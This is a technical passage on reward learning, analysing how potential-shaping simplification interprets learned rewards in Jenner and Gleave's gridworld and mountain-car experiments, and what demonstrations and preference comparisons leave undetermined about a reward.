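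The AIRL result is harder to reconcile with earlier work. In the 16-state processes described above, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL with a reward over states and actions learned a shaped version of the advantage function. In a deterministic gridworld, the exact advantage function is the true reward plus shaping, so simplification should have recovered something like the plain Goal reward. The AIRL rewards in the gridworld must therefore have been something other than a shaped advantage function.

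All of this evidence consists of plots. Jenner and Gleave do not report the size of the residual, the value of the simplification objective before and after simplification, or the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, although they knew the true reward and could have computed that distance. They also trained no agents on the learned rewards, so the regret is unknown. "Very noisy" is a judgement by eye, and readers cannot tell from it whether simplification removed a tenth of the difference or most of it.

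Gleave does give distances of this kind for another task, a maze called PointMaze. EPIC distances range from 0 to 1. Measured on transitions from a random policy, the reward learned from preferences was 0.069 from the true reward. An AIRL reward that depended only on the state was at 0.57, and one that also depended on the action was at 0.78. EPIC ignores shaping and scale, so these gaps are not harmless shaping. As in the gridworld plots, AIRL was further from the truth than preference learning, but the PointMaze distances cannot replace the missing gridworld ones.

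### Mountain car

The last experiments used mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. Position and velocity vary continuously, so Jenner and Gleave could not plot every transition. Instead, they plotted the reward over time while an expert drove the car through five episodes. They computed the cost function on transitions from the same distribution, so both the search and the plots cover only the expert's route. Small neural networks represented the learned reward and, in most cases, the potential.

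Both learned rewards in this experiment came from DRLHP. For the first, a program compared pairs of driving fragments by their return under the plain true reward. It chose each fragment with a probability that rose with its return, so two fragments with equal returns were equally likely to be chosen. The true reward here is sparse, so many pairs may have had nearly even odds.

For the second, Jenner and Gleave learned the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return from each state, and used it as a potential to shape the true reward. The program then compared fragments by the shaped reward. Over a fragment of k steps, this shaping adds γᵏV(end) − V(start) to the discounted return, where V is the value function. A fragment that leaves the car better placed than it began therefore scores higher, even if the car never reaches the top. The design imitates people, who tend to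 reward progress before the goal is reached.

Both learned rewards were noisy and stayed noisy after simplification, but the simplified curves were much simpler than the originals, especially for the value-shaped data. One would expect the largest improvement there, because the training data contained a lot of shaping for the search to remove. Sparsity worked better than smoothness, and the absolute-value and logarithmic versions gave almost the same results.

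Jenner and Gleave's second inference, which goes further than the first, is that the noise left in these plots is "likely an accurate depiction of errors in the learned reward". If so, a designer without access to the true reward could use simplification as a diagnostic tool and read the errors directly from the plot. In the conclusion they suggest more generally that reward learning algorithms often converge to something far from what the user wanted. That is a broad claim, given that their evidence is synthetic data from two small environments.

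### The control behind the second inference

Noise can survive simplification because it is real error, or because the search failed to find the right potential. To rule out the second explanation, Jenner and Gleave ran the same procedure on mountain-car rewards made by shaping the true reward. A perfect search could undo all of this shaping. In the main text, they report that the procedure recovered simple, noise-free rewards.

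The captions in their appendix are more qualified. They tested three shaped rewards, and the labels in Gleave's thesis identify the potentials as linear, negative linear and random. With the logarithmic costs, the search recovers the true reward exactly, up to a constant shift, for the two linear potentials. For the random potential, the most complex of the three, it "significantly simplifies the reward" but does not recover it. The absolute-value costs appear to do less well on the random potential.

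The partial result matters more than the two exact ones. A linear potential in mountain car is a weighted sum of position and velocity, so there are very few numbers to find. Jenner and Gleave also mention that they replaced the network with a linear potential in some cases where that was enough. If the linear controls were among those cases, the search had exactly the right form of potential from the start. The shaping in a learned reward need not be that simple, so the random potential is the closer analogue. In that case the reward differed from the true reward only by shaping and contained no error, yet the search did not remove all the structure, which shows that leftover structure can come from the search.

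Jenner and Gleave do not describe what was left behind as noise. It may have been a smooth curve, unlike the jagged remainder in the learned rewards, and their claim of noise-free recovery would then be accurate if "simple" is read loosely. The plots make this hard to settle because their scales differ. In Gleave's version, the vertical axes run from about −6 to 8 for the controls and from about −0.1 to 0.3 for the learned rewards. A jitter of 0.05 would fill an eighth of the height of a learned-reward plot but less than half a percent of a control plot, where it would be practically invisible. The learned rewards may also have a smaller natural scale than the true one, so a fair comparison would divide each remainder by the size of that reward's signal.

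Two more controls would have been useful. One is value-function shaping, the only kind of shaping that Jenner and Gleave deliberately put into the training data. The other is a reward with a known amount of added noise. Their description of the set-up mentions hand-designed rewards with "shaping and/or noise added", but they plot none with added noise. A reward with both shaping and known noise would have tested the second inference directly, by showing whether simplification removes the shaping and leaves the noise unchanged.

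The gridworld result does not depend on this control. The search there had a free potential value for every square and succeeded even with random shaping, so a failed search is a much less likely explanation for the remaining noise. This may or may not be enough to support the first inference.

### Limits and later work

Jenner and Gleave point out that potential shaping is too small a class in one sense and too large in another. It is too large because equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to train on. An agent trained on the noisy original may learn a different policy from the one the simple plot suggests, especially in tasks where good policies are hard to find. Jenner and Gleave add that shaping's effect on training is hard to reason about, and that this limitation matters only when trained practitioners use the tool.

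The class is too small because designers seldom need a reward to work under every possible set of dynamics. If some facts about the dynamics are certain, a larger class may be just as safe and would allow more simplification, though Jenner and Gleave did not test one.

They also think their costs are probably far from the best available, and they treat their results as a lower bound on what the approach can achieve. Different plots may call for different costs. For a saliency map, making the gradients of the reward sparse might help more than making the reward itself sparse. Their plots show the noise that remained under four particular costs, and another cost might have produced a more readable equivalent of the same learned reward.

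No later study appears to have repeated these experiments or extended the method. The closest work compares rewards with each other, which does not require finding a readable one. *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022) defines a class of distances that includes EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) presents a canonical form with more averaging terms than EPIC's. The potential of each randomly drawn group of states appears twice in this form, with opposite signs, so shaping cancels within each group, whereas in EPIC it cancels only if the groups have the same average potential. Either approach could supply the number missing from the gridworld and mountain-car plots, if a reference reward is available for comparison.

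## What a simplification result proves

Jenner and Gleave inferred from the noise left in their gridworld plots that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true reward. A simple inequality between costs makes this kind of argument exact. It can prove that a learned reward is not shaping-equivalent to the true one, but it cannot prove equivalence or measure how large or harmful the difference is.

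### The cost inequality

Let J(R) be the cost of a reward R, and let m(R) be the lowest cost among all rewards that are shaping-equivalent to R. Suppose a learned reward L is the true reward T plus shaping. Subtracting that shaping turns L back into T, so T is one of the rewards in the search. The lowest cost therefore cannot be higher than the cost of T:

m(L) ≤ J(T).

If m(L) is higher than J(T), then L is not a shaped version of T. In the five-state example, J is the sum of absolute rewards, and J(T) is 1.3. If the smallest sum among a learned reward's equivalents is 1.4, that reward must differ from T by more than shaping.

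A stricter test is whether m(L) equals m(T), which is 0.90 in the example, because equivalent rewards belong to the same class and so must have the same m. But anyone who can compute m(T) has the true reward and could subtract it from L, which is more informative. The inequality is more useful to someone who knows only an upper limit on J(T). For example, a designer who is sure that the true reward is 1 on at most three steps of a grid and 0 elsewhere knows that J(T) is at most 3, even without knowing which steps earn the reward.

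If no equivalent of L is simple, a designer who lacks even that knowledge can conclude only that L is not a shaped version of any simple reward. The learning method may have made errors, or the true reward may be complicated. A good reward for considerate driving, for example, probably depends on many things, and we have no particular reason to expect it to have a sparse or smooth equivalent.

### Scale, discounting and coverage

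The comparison fails if the two rewards have different scales. Twice the true reward plus shaping has a minimum of 1.80, which is above 1.3, even though it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. With the absolute-value cost, one remedy is to divide each minimum by the size of the reward's divergence-free form (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Rescaling multiplies the minimum and the size by the same factor, and shaping changes neither, so a shaped and rescaled copy of the true reward has the same ratio as the true reward.

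The search also has to use the same discount factor as the shaping. The reward in the five-state table was shaped with γ = 0.9. Simplifying it with γ = 0.99 gives a minimum of 0.33 instead of 0.90, and the simplified reward wrongly ranks the route through C above the route through E. If all the potentials in the table had the opposite sign, the minimum would be 1.71, and the inequality would reject a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping.

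Both costs must cover the same steps with the same weights, and the choice of steps matters. If the search covers only the best route (A→B, B→D and D→D), the minimum is 0 for every learned reward, right or wrong, because the three potentials can always be chosen to turn the three rewards into zeros. The same happens on any route where each state has only one successor. Let Φ(s) be the return that the expert will still collect from s under the learned reward. That return equals the reward of the next step plus γ times the return from the next state, so R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is zero at every step.

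This is a problem for the mountain-car plots, where the search covered only the expert's driving. The standard mountain-car dynamics are deterministic, so if the expert always took the same action in the same state, an unrestricted potential could flatten any learned reward to zero along the plotted route. Jenner and Gleave describe the remaining noise as "likely not removable by potential shaping". For such an expert, the plots show only that a small network and gradient descent did not remove it. A perfect search would also have flattened the shaped controls, true reward included, so their recovery must have depended on a restricted potential or an incomplete search. An expert that acts partly at random would leave more to compare, because the same state would lead to different next states.

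### Finding the lowest cost

Refuting equivalence requires knowing the lowest cost in the whole class. A search that stops early or gets stuck returns a cost that is too high, which may lead us to reject a reward that is actually equivalent. It cannot make us miss a rejection that the true minimum would justify, because any cost below J(T) means the minimum is also below J(T).

With the absolute-value cost and a separate potential for every state, the true minimum can be found. Candes and Tao (2004) study a problem of the same form in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. A sender encodes a message as a longer string of numbers, and a few of those numbers arrive with arbitrary errors. The receiver looks for the message whose encoding has the smallest sum of absolute differences from the received string. In reward simplification, the potential corresponds to the message, the shaping terms to its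 encoding, and a sparse true reward to the transmission errors.

Candes and Tao rewrite the search as a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For rewards, one adds a variable t for each step, requires

−t ≤ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ≤ t,

and minimises the sum of these variables. Any local minimum of a linear programme is also a global one, and standard software solves such problems efficiently. The 10 by 10 grid needs 100 potentials and 460 bounds, which is a small problem. The absolute-value version of smoothness leads to a linear programme too, with bounds on the differences between consecutive rewards.

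Readers can also check the answer without trusting the software. The check assigns each step a number u between −1 and 1, so that at every state the outgoing numbers add up to γ times the incoming ones. These numbers form a divergence-free reward, which Jenner and colleagues prove is orthogonal to all shaping. The sum of u × R over all steps is therefore the same for every reward in the class. Since no u is larger than 1 in size, that sum cannot exceed the sum of absolute rewards for any reward in the class. In the example, u is 1 on A→B, 0.9 on B→D, −1 on A→C, −0.9 on C→D and 0 elsewhere. The sum of u × R for the true reward is 0.9, so no equivalent reward has a sum of absolute rewards below 0.90. The sum of u × R is also the curl of the true reward on the diamond through B and C.

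Logarithmic costs have no such guarantee. In *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007) analyse penalties of the form log(1 + |x|/ε), where ε is a positive constant. A small ε makes the penalty closer to a count of non-zero values, as a sparsity cost should be. But the penalty is concave, so their algorithm may stop at a local minimum, and a smaller ε makes that more likely. They recommend starting from the absolute-value solution and setting ε slightly below the expected size of the non-zero values.

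Jenner and Gleave set ε = 1 in their logarithmic cost. The learned mountain-car rewards reached only about 0.3, where the logarithmic penalty is 0.26 and the absolute-value penalty is 0.3. The two costs are almost the same over that range, which may be why they gave almost the same results on the learned rewards. The shaped controls had values up to about 8, where the logarithmic penalty is 2.2 and the absolute-value penalty is 8, and the logarithmic cost seemed to do better on them. If the potential is a neural network, the search is no longer a linear programme, even with the absolute-value cost.

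### Wrong rewards with low costs

A low minimum is weak evidence that a reward is correct. The five-state example shows this with a single error on the step from C to D, whose true reward is 0. There are three routes from A to D. The equivalent reward that reaches the minimum gives zero to the route with the middle return and puts each other route's difference from that return on its first step. The minimum is therefore the difference between the highest and lowest route returns.

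| Error on C→D | Return via B | Return via C | Return via E | Lowest cost | Best route | Best route if B is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.27 | 1.35 | B | E |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.90 | B | E |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.63 | B | C |
| 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.27 | 0.90 | C | C |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 1.08 | C | C |

An error of 0.5 lowers the minimum from 0.90 to 0.63, so the wrong reward has a simpler equivalent than the correct one. The agent still goes through B and loses no return. If someone then blocks the way to B, the learned reward ranks C above E, although the true return is 0 at C and 0.27 at E.

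With an error of 1.5, the agent goes through C and loses the whole 0.9 it could have earned through B. The minimum of 1.08 is still below the true reward's cost of 1.3, so the inequality does not reject this reward. It rejects positive errors on this step only when they exceed about 1.74.

Comparing the minimum with 0.90 instead of 1.3 would catch both errors, but it would miss an error of 1.3, which also sends the agent through C. The −0.5 error makes the worst route look even worse and leaves the order of the three routes unchanged, whichever of them are blocked. Its minimum is 1.35, so the inequality rejects it. The rejection is correct because the reward is not equivalent, but in this case it does not show that the error is harmful.

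Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one detects all of these errors. With an error of 0.5, the curl of the difference has magnitude 0.45 on both diamonds that include C and is 0 on the diamond through B and E. With an error of 1.5, the two non-zero curls have magnitude 1.35. In both cases, the curls indicate that the error is on the route through C.

Even without a reference reward, simplification may make an error easier to recognise. For the reward with an error of 1.5, the simplest equivalent has 0.45 on A→C, −0.63 on A→E and 0 everywhere else. A person who knows that C is a poor choice would see at once that something is wrong. Simplification makes the plot readable, but the evidence of an error comes from the person's knowledge of the task.

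### Why random error survives

The earlier estimate that shaping can remove only about 22% of independent random error in the gridworld comes from counting dimensions. The numbers are rounder on a 10 by 10 grid where every square allows all five actions and a move into the edge leaves the agent in place. The reward function then has 500 values, one for each state and action, and a potential has 100.

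Jenner and colleagues prove that different potentials always produce different shaping terms when γ is below 1 and every state lies on a loop, as it does here. The shaping terms therefore fill a 100-dimensional part of a 500-dimensional space. Independent errors with equal variance spread evenly over all 500 dimensions on average. The least-squares split removes the part in the 100 shaping dimensions, which is 20% of the expected squared error. If the errors are normally distributed, the share removed has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so it is nearly always between 15% and 25%. The typical size of the noise falls by only about 11%, which is hard to see on a plot. These figures come from the dimension count alone, and no published experiment has measured them.

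The absolute-value search treats noise a little differently. With independent potentials, it always has an optimal solution that gives a reward of exactly zero to at least as many steps as there are states. On this grid, at least 100 of the 500 steps are blank in that solution, even if the learned reward is pure noise. The plot then looks somewhat cleaner, although the noise contained no deliberately added shaping or hidden information about the task. A slight improvement after simplification, like the one in the DRLHP gridworld plots, is therefore poor evidence that the removed part was shaping in any interesting sense.

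How much noise survives simplification depends heavily on the number of steps per state. The five-state example has seven steps and five potentials, so least squares removes 71% of independent noise. On a route with one successor per state, it removes all of it. The researcher's choice of which steps to include can therefore make a learned reward look very noisy or perfectly clean after simplification.

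When errors are not independent, anywhere from none to all of the error can survive simplification. For example, simplification removes a constant error in an endless task but leaves a divergence-free error unchanged. Neural networks tend to make related errors in similar states, so the 20% figure is less reliable for them. Systematic errors can also survive in any proportion. Surviving noise rules out exact equivalence, but it can come from either random or systematic error.

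### When the simplest equivalent is the true reward

Simplification recovered the gridworld's Goal reward from several shaped versions, but in the five-state example it moves the reward to different steps. The results differ because of how many steps lead into the rewarded states. Only one step leads into B, so a reward of 1 on B→D is shaping-equivalent to a reward of 0.9 on A→B. The search selects the second because it is smaller. In general, discounting makes the equivalent reward smaller when it is placed earlier on a route, as long as no other steps join the route. If several steps lead into a state, moving the reward back one step means putting a reward on each of them, and each one adds to the total that the search minimizes.

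The numbers u give an exact test of whether any equivalent reward has a smaller sum of absolute values than the true reward. None does if u can be 1 wherever the true reward is positive, −1 wherever it is negative, and between −1 and 1 elsewhere, because the sum of u × R then equals the true reward's absolute sum. If u is also strictly between −1 and 1 on every zero-reward step, and every non-zero potential changes at least one of those steps, the true reward is the only one with the smallest absolute sum. Candes and Tao's proof uses a condition of this kind. In the five-state example the condition fails at B, because u = 1 on B→D would require u = 1/0.9 = 1.11 on A→B, which is above the limit of 1.

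Suitable numbers exist for the Goal reward when γ is 0.9 and every step that ends on the corner square earns 1, including staying there. We set u to 1 on these three steps and to 0.85 on each of the two steps that leave the corner. The rest of the grid can then be balanced with numbers no larger than 0.9 in absolute value, on steps from four nearby squares. Goal is therefore the only reward in its class with the smallest total absolute value, and the same is true of any positive multiple of Goal in its own class. If a learned reward had been a shaped copy of Goal at any scale, a complete absolute-value search would have returned a reward that is nonzero only on steps that end on the corner square.

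Jenner and Gleave's search returned noise, and a failed search is unlikely in the gridworld, so their first inference is sound for Goal. It is also rather weak, because exact equivalence requires every curl to match, and a reward fitted to limited data will almost always have some random error that prevents this. Ruling out exact equivalence does not show whether the errors are large.

Candes and Tao show that a sparse vector can often be recovered exactly when the encoding is random. In their experiments, recovery succeeded with up to about 17% of the received values corrupted when there were twice as many values as unknowns, and up to about 34% when there were four times as many. Their guarantee for such codes covers only fractions below 0.04%. Shaping is not a random code, so these results do not directly apply to the grid, even though it has 4.6 steps per state and only three rewarded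 steps. Each potential affects only the steps into and out of one state, which allows a reward to move from B→D to A→B with a lower objective value.

Minimizing the sum of absolute values can miss a sparse answer in other settings too. Candès and colleagues give an example with three unknown values and two equations. The true values are 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but ⅓, 0 and ⅓ also satisfy the equations and add up to only ⅔. Repeatedly changing the weights to penalize small values relatively more can correct such mistakes. In a test with 512 values, 130 of them non-zero, and 256 measurements, the unweighted method made errors of up to 0.49, and two rounds of reweighting recovered every value. Reweighting improves the search for a sparse reward but does not help if the true reward is not sparse.

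The clearest experiments on simplicity as a guide to the true reward concern rewards that change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so that better actions are more likely but no action has zero probability. The expert's policy πₜ then determines the reward at time t up to a free function ν:

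rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)].

The terms with ν are shaping with the potential −ν, averaged over the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves similarly, for more general state and action spaces, that such an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on events the expert never produces. A preference for simplicity can only be used to select among the rewards consistent with that behaviour.

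Shehab and colleagues choose the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval until no constant reward can explain the policy throughout it. This finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time, although sparsity problems are hard in general. Preferring fewer changes is effective because a constant reward has to satisfy many equations at once. In their 5 by 5 grid with five actions, an interval of two time steps gives 250 equations for 175 unknowns, so a constant reward will rarely fit an interval that spans a real change.

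They tested it on ten random rewards, each with five changes over 50 time steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times in every case. With an estimated policy, it needed far more data than one might expect:

| Number of recorded runs | Average number of changes found | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
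| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

An agreement of 1 is perfect, and random intervals would score about 0. The score measures only when the reward changes, not its values between changes. With fewer runs, the simplest reward that fits the data is too simple. It never has more changes than the true reward, as the cost inequality predicts whenever the true reward is among the candidates.

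Shehab and colleagues accept any reward whose policy is within a calculated margin of the estimated one, so that the true reward stays among the candidates. They warn that even small errors in the policy can destroy the sparse structure of the underlying reward. Jenner and Gleave allow no margin and search only exact equivalents of the noisy learned reward, which almost certainly do not include the true one. Adding a margin to their method would let it remove noise, but the result might have different optimal policies from the learned reward. It would be an estimate of the true reward and would no longer accurately represent the learned one, which a designer needs to understand before deploying it.

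A second prior assumes that the reward at every time step is a mixture of a few fixed patterns, which means that the table of rewards has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) instead, just as an absolute-value penalty is used to encourage sparsity. They tested the learned reward by training new policies in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave, and measuring how well each policy predicted behaviour that is optimal under the true reward. The learned reward closed about 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and training on the true reward in the grid with barriers, and about 73% in the other. Two older methods did worse in both grids. The true rewards in these tests were mixtures of two patterns, so the results show how well the prior works when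 it is correct.

*What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (2025) also assumes low rank, but for rewards that the learner observes directly at least sometimes. It gives an error bound for recovering a low-rank table from observations with a few large deviations and random noise. Shaping ambiguity does not arise, because the data are reward values, not behaviour.

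Simplicity becomes a less reliable way to choose a reward as the set of candidates grows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers all the rewards that fit a set of imperfect demonstrations, including a constant reward, under which every policy is equally good. A linear-programming solver may return that constant reward. To avoid this, the method adds constraints and chooses the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. The baseline adds information about the task that no measure of simplicity could supply.

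*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem goes further when nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is. The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Someone who pursues a reward competently behaves exactly like someone who pursues its negative and always chooses badly. The two descriptions are about equally complex, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces each. Some of the simplest descriptions are degenerate, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, paired with a planner that looks only one step ahead.

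Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. It also does not affect Jenner and Gleave's experiments, where they generated the data themselves and knew the rule behind it. With human data, the learning method has to assume such a rule before it can fit a reward. Simplification by shaping cannot correct a wrong assumption, because shaping does not change the learned reward's optimal policies.

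## What each way of learning a reward leaves undetermined

A learned reward can contain arbitrary shaping only if the training data do not determine the potential. Every potential then fits the data equally well, and the one in the learned reward depends on accidents such as the network's initial weights. If the data do constrain the potential, a reward with the wrong potential fits them badly, and its noise can't be dismissed as harmless shaping. Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by asking which changes to the reward would leave each source's data exactly the same, even with unlimited data.

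### Demonstrations from an expert whose actions vary

Theories of learning from demonstrations often assume an entropy-regularised expert, who, like the one in Shehab and colleagues' work, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Let λ be the weight of that bonus, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, later bonuses included. The probability of each action is

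π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The value of the state, V(s), is λ times the logarithm of that sum.

In the five-state example with λ = 1, the action values at A are 0.9 for B, 0 for C and 0.27 for E. The expert therefore goes to B 52% of the time, to E 27% and to C 21%. Shaping lowers all three values by 2, so every exponential shrinks by the same factor. That factor cancels from the fraction, so the probabilities do not change.

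The same happens for any potential. Suppose shaping lowers the value of each next state s′ by Φ(s′). With deterministic dynamics, the new action value in s is

R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action value in s falls by Φ(s), and so does V(s), consistent with the supposition. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the full proof, including random dynamics, and shows that no other solution exists. We therefore cannot use this expert's demonstrations to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

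The converse also takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives the relation that Shehab and colleagues use, here for a reward that stays the same over time:

λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

If two rewards R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy, the right-hand sides must be equal, so R₁ − R₂ = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), with Φ = V₂ − V₁. This difference is shaping averaged over the next state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) expresses the same result by showing that, for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and those values. Kang traces the finding to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for an equivalent model of people's choices.

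Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. On the 10 by 10 grid with five actions per square, the reward has 500 values, but the policy has only 400 independent probabilities because the five in each square add up to 1. The remaining 100 unknowns are the values of the potential, one per square. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying λ and the reward by the same number leaves the policy unchanged.

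Demonstrations of this kind are the most favourable case for treating noise as shaping. But if the learned reward implies even slightly different action probabilities from the expert's, it is not shaping-equivalent to the true reward, and limited data cause such errors. Cao and colleagues estimate the policy by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. If an action has a probability of 1% and the expert visits the state 100 times, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears, in which case the logarithm of its estimated probability is minus infinity. Values for actions that the expert avoids therefore tend to be the noisiest, and no potential can fully remove that noise.

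### Greedy experts and steps the expert never takes

An expert who always takes the best action leaves much more about the reward undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others are. The same is true of an expert who usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random.

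In the five-state example, a greedy expert always goes through B. The reward on C→D could be −37 or 0.5, because neither value makes C the better route. Neither change is shaping, and changing the reward to 0.5 does harm once someone blocks the way to B. Cao and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a constant reward, which fits any greedy expert.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour determines the reward up to shaping, except at state-action pairs with probability zero. The rewards of those pairs can make a plot look very noisy even with unlimited data, and subtracting a potential will not remove the apparent noise.

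However, this expert gives every action a positive probability, so with finitely many states and actions, the free pairs are only in states the agent cannot reach from the start. If every run in the example began at B, the rewards for the three steps out of A would be free. If runs begin at A, the expert eventually takes every step, and none of the rewards are free in this sense.

If a reachable step is missing from the recordings, more runs would determine its reward. Until then, the value a network assigns to that step comes from how the network behaves on similar inputs. A noisy patch in a plot could therefore come from an unreachable state, a rarely recorded step or a free potential, and only the free potential is shaping.

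### Fixing the potential

More runs from the same expert in the same environment do not help determine the potential. But Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward up to a constant if they are optimal for the same reward under different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. On the grid, we can use each policy to write the same 500 reward values in terms of 100 unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns.

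Economists usually fix the potential by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor action is replacement, which has a known cost. The expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor then determine every other reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to any known weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state, which helps when no single action has a known reward or when the expert seldom takes the action that does.

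The 2025 method starts with log π(a|s), which explains the expert's behaviour when used as a reward with λ = 1. In the five-state example, this reward is −0.66 on A→B, −1.56 on A→C, −1.29 on A→E and 0 on every other step. Setting the anchor A→C and all later steps to zero gives 0.9 on A→B and 0.27 on A→E. This is the same canonical form that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues' method gave for a fixed policy through C, but here it is obtained from behaviour and the known dynamics. It differs from the true reward, in which B→D is worth 1 rather than 0. This error can't be detected from the demonstrations because both rewards lead to the same policy.

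Some methods fix the potential implicitly. Cao and colleagues show that a common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in effect assumes that every state has the same value, so the demonstrator need not look ahead. The learned reward for a step then has to include the step's later consequences, good or bad.

The form of the reward model also matters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are weighted sums of given features. A change in the weights leaves the expert's behaviour the same only if the change it makes to the reward is shaping, apart from values on probability-zero pairs. If no combination of the features is shaping in this sense, demonstrations determine the weights completely, and a designer cannot attribute errors in them to a free potential.

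For many purposes, the choice of potential makes no difference. The 2025 paper proves that every reward that explains the behaviour exactly gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The choice matters if the dynamics or discount factor changes, or if someone wants to interpret the reward itself, for example from a plot.

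### The two parts of AIRL

AIRL's score, as described earlier, is f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), with g for the reward and h for the potential. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the agent's runs match the expert's. The discriminator can then do no better than D = ½ everywhere. Since D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), this requires

f = log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, including the bonus for randomness. This is why the full score tends towards an advantage function, as Fu and colleagues saw in their 16-state experiment. Kang adds that the score contains no more information than the expert's action probabilities.

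Splitting the score into reward and potential takes further assumptions. Kang shows that g equals the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold:

- The true reward and g depend only on the current state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The states are sufficiently connected. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Chains of links must connect all the states, and every state must be the next state of some step.
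- Training reaches the exact solution, with f = log π on every possible step.

Let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in h, and let δ(s) be the error in g. The two errors must cancel in the score, so δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0 on every step. If s can lead to either x or y, the equation holds for both, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Chains of links extend this equality to all the states, so Δ is a constant c and δ is (1 − γ)c.

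The gridworld has enough links, because an agent can stay on a square or move to a neighbour, which links the two squares. The five-state example has too few, because B, C and E are linked through A but nothing links them to D. The true reward, written as a function of the state, is 1 at B, 0.3 at E and 0 elsewhere. AIRL could equally well learn a reward of −0.9 at A, 2 at B, 1 at C, 1.3 at E and 0 at D. Under both rewards, the routes through B, C and E have returns of 0.9, 0 and 0.27. If someone opens a direct path from A to D, its true return is 0, the same as the route through C, but its return under the second reward is −0.9.

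If g may depend on the action, any potential can move between g and h, so the split is arbitrary even in a well-connected environment. When the dynamics are random, the score depends on the state the agent reaches but log π(a|s) does not, so the two may be impossible to match exactly. Even if they match on average, some errors can remain hidden. Suppose one action leads to x or z with equal probability and another always leads to y. Errors of 0 at x, 1 at y and 2 at z have the same average under both actions, so the expert's choice between the actions cannot reveal the errors.

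Incomplete training is a likelier cause of the noisy AIRL plots in Jenner and Gleave's gridworld than an arbitrary split between reward and potential, because their search should have removed any potential left in the reward. If the agent does not yet match the expert, the discriminator's score partly reflects how far training has progressed. A greedy expert would make this worse, because log π(a|s) is minus infinity for any action the expert never takes. The score for such an action has no finite target, so its final value depends on when training stops.

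### Comparisons judged by reward

Comparisons of short clips constrain the potential much more directly. By the telescoping argument, shaping changes the discounted sum of rewards over a clip of k steps by

γᵏΦ(end) − Φ(start).

Comparing two clips with the same start, end and length gives no information about the potential, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount. If the clips end in different states, shaping usually changes their returns by different amounts, which alters the predicted choice.

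DRLHP adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which makes shaping even easier to detect, because the potentials of intermediate states don't fully cancel when γ is below 1. In the five-state example, the summed true reward is 1 for the route through B and 0 for the route through C, so the model predicts that a person prefers B 73% of the time. The summed shaped rewards are −1.5 and −1.7, which predicts 55%. For the single steps B→D and C→D, the true reward again predicts 73%, but the shaped reward predicts less than 0.1%, so a few dozen labels would be enough to reject the shaped reward.

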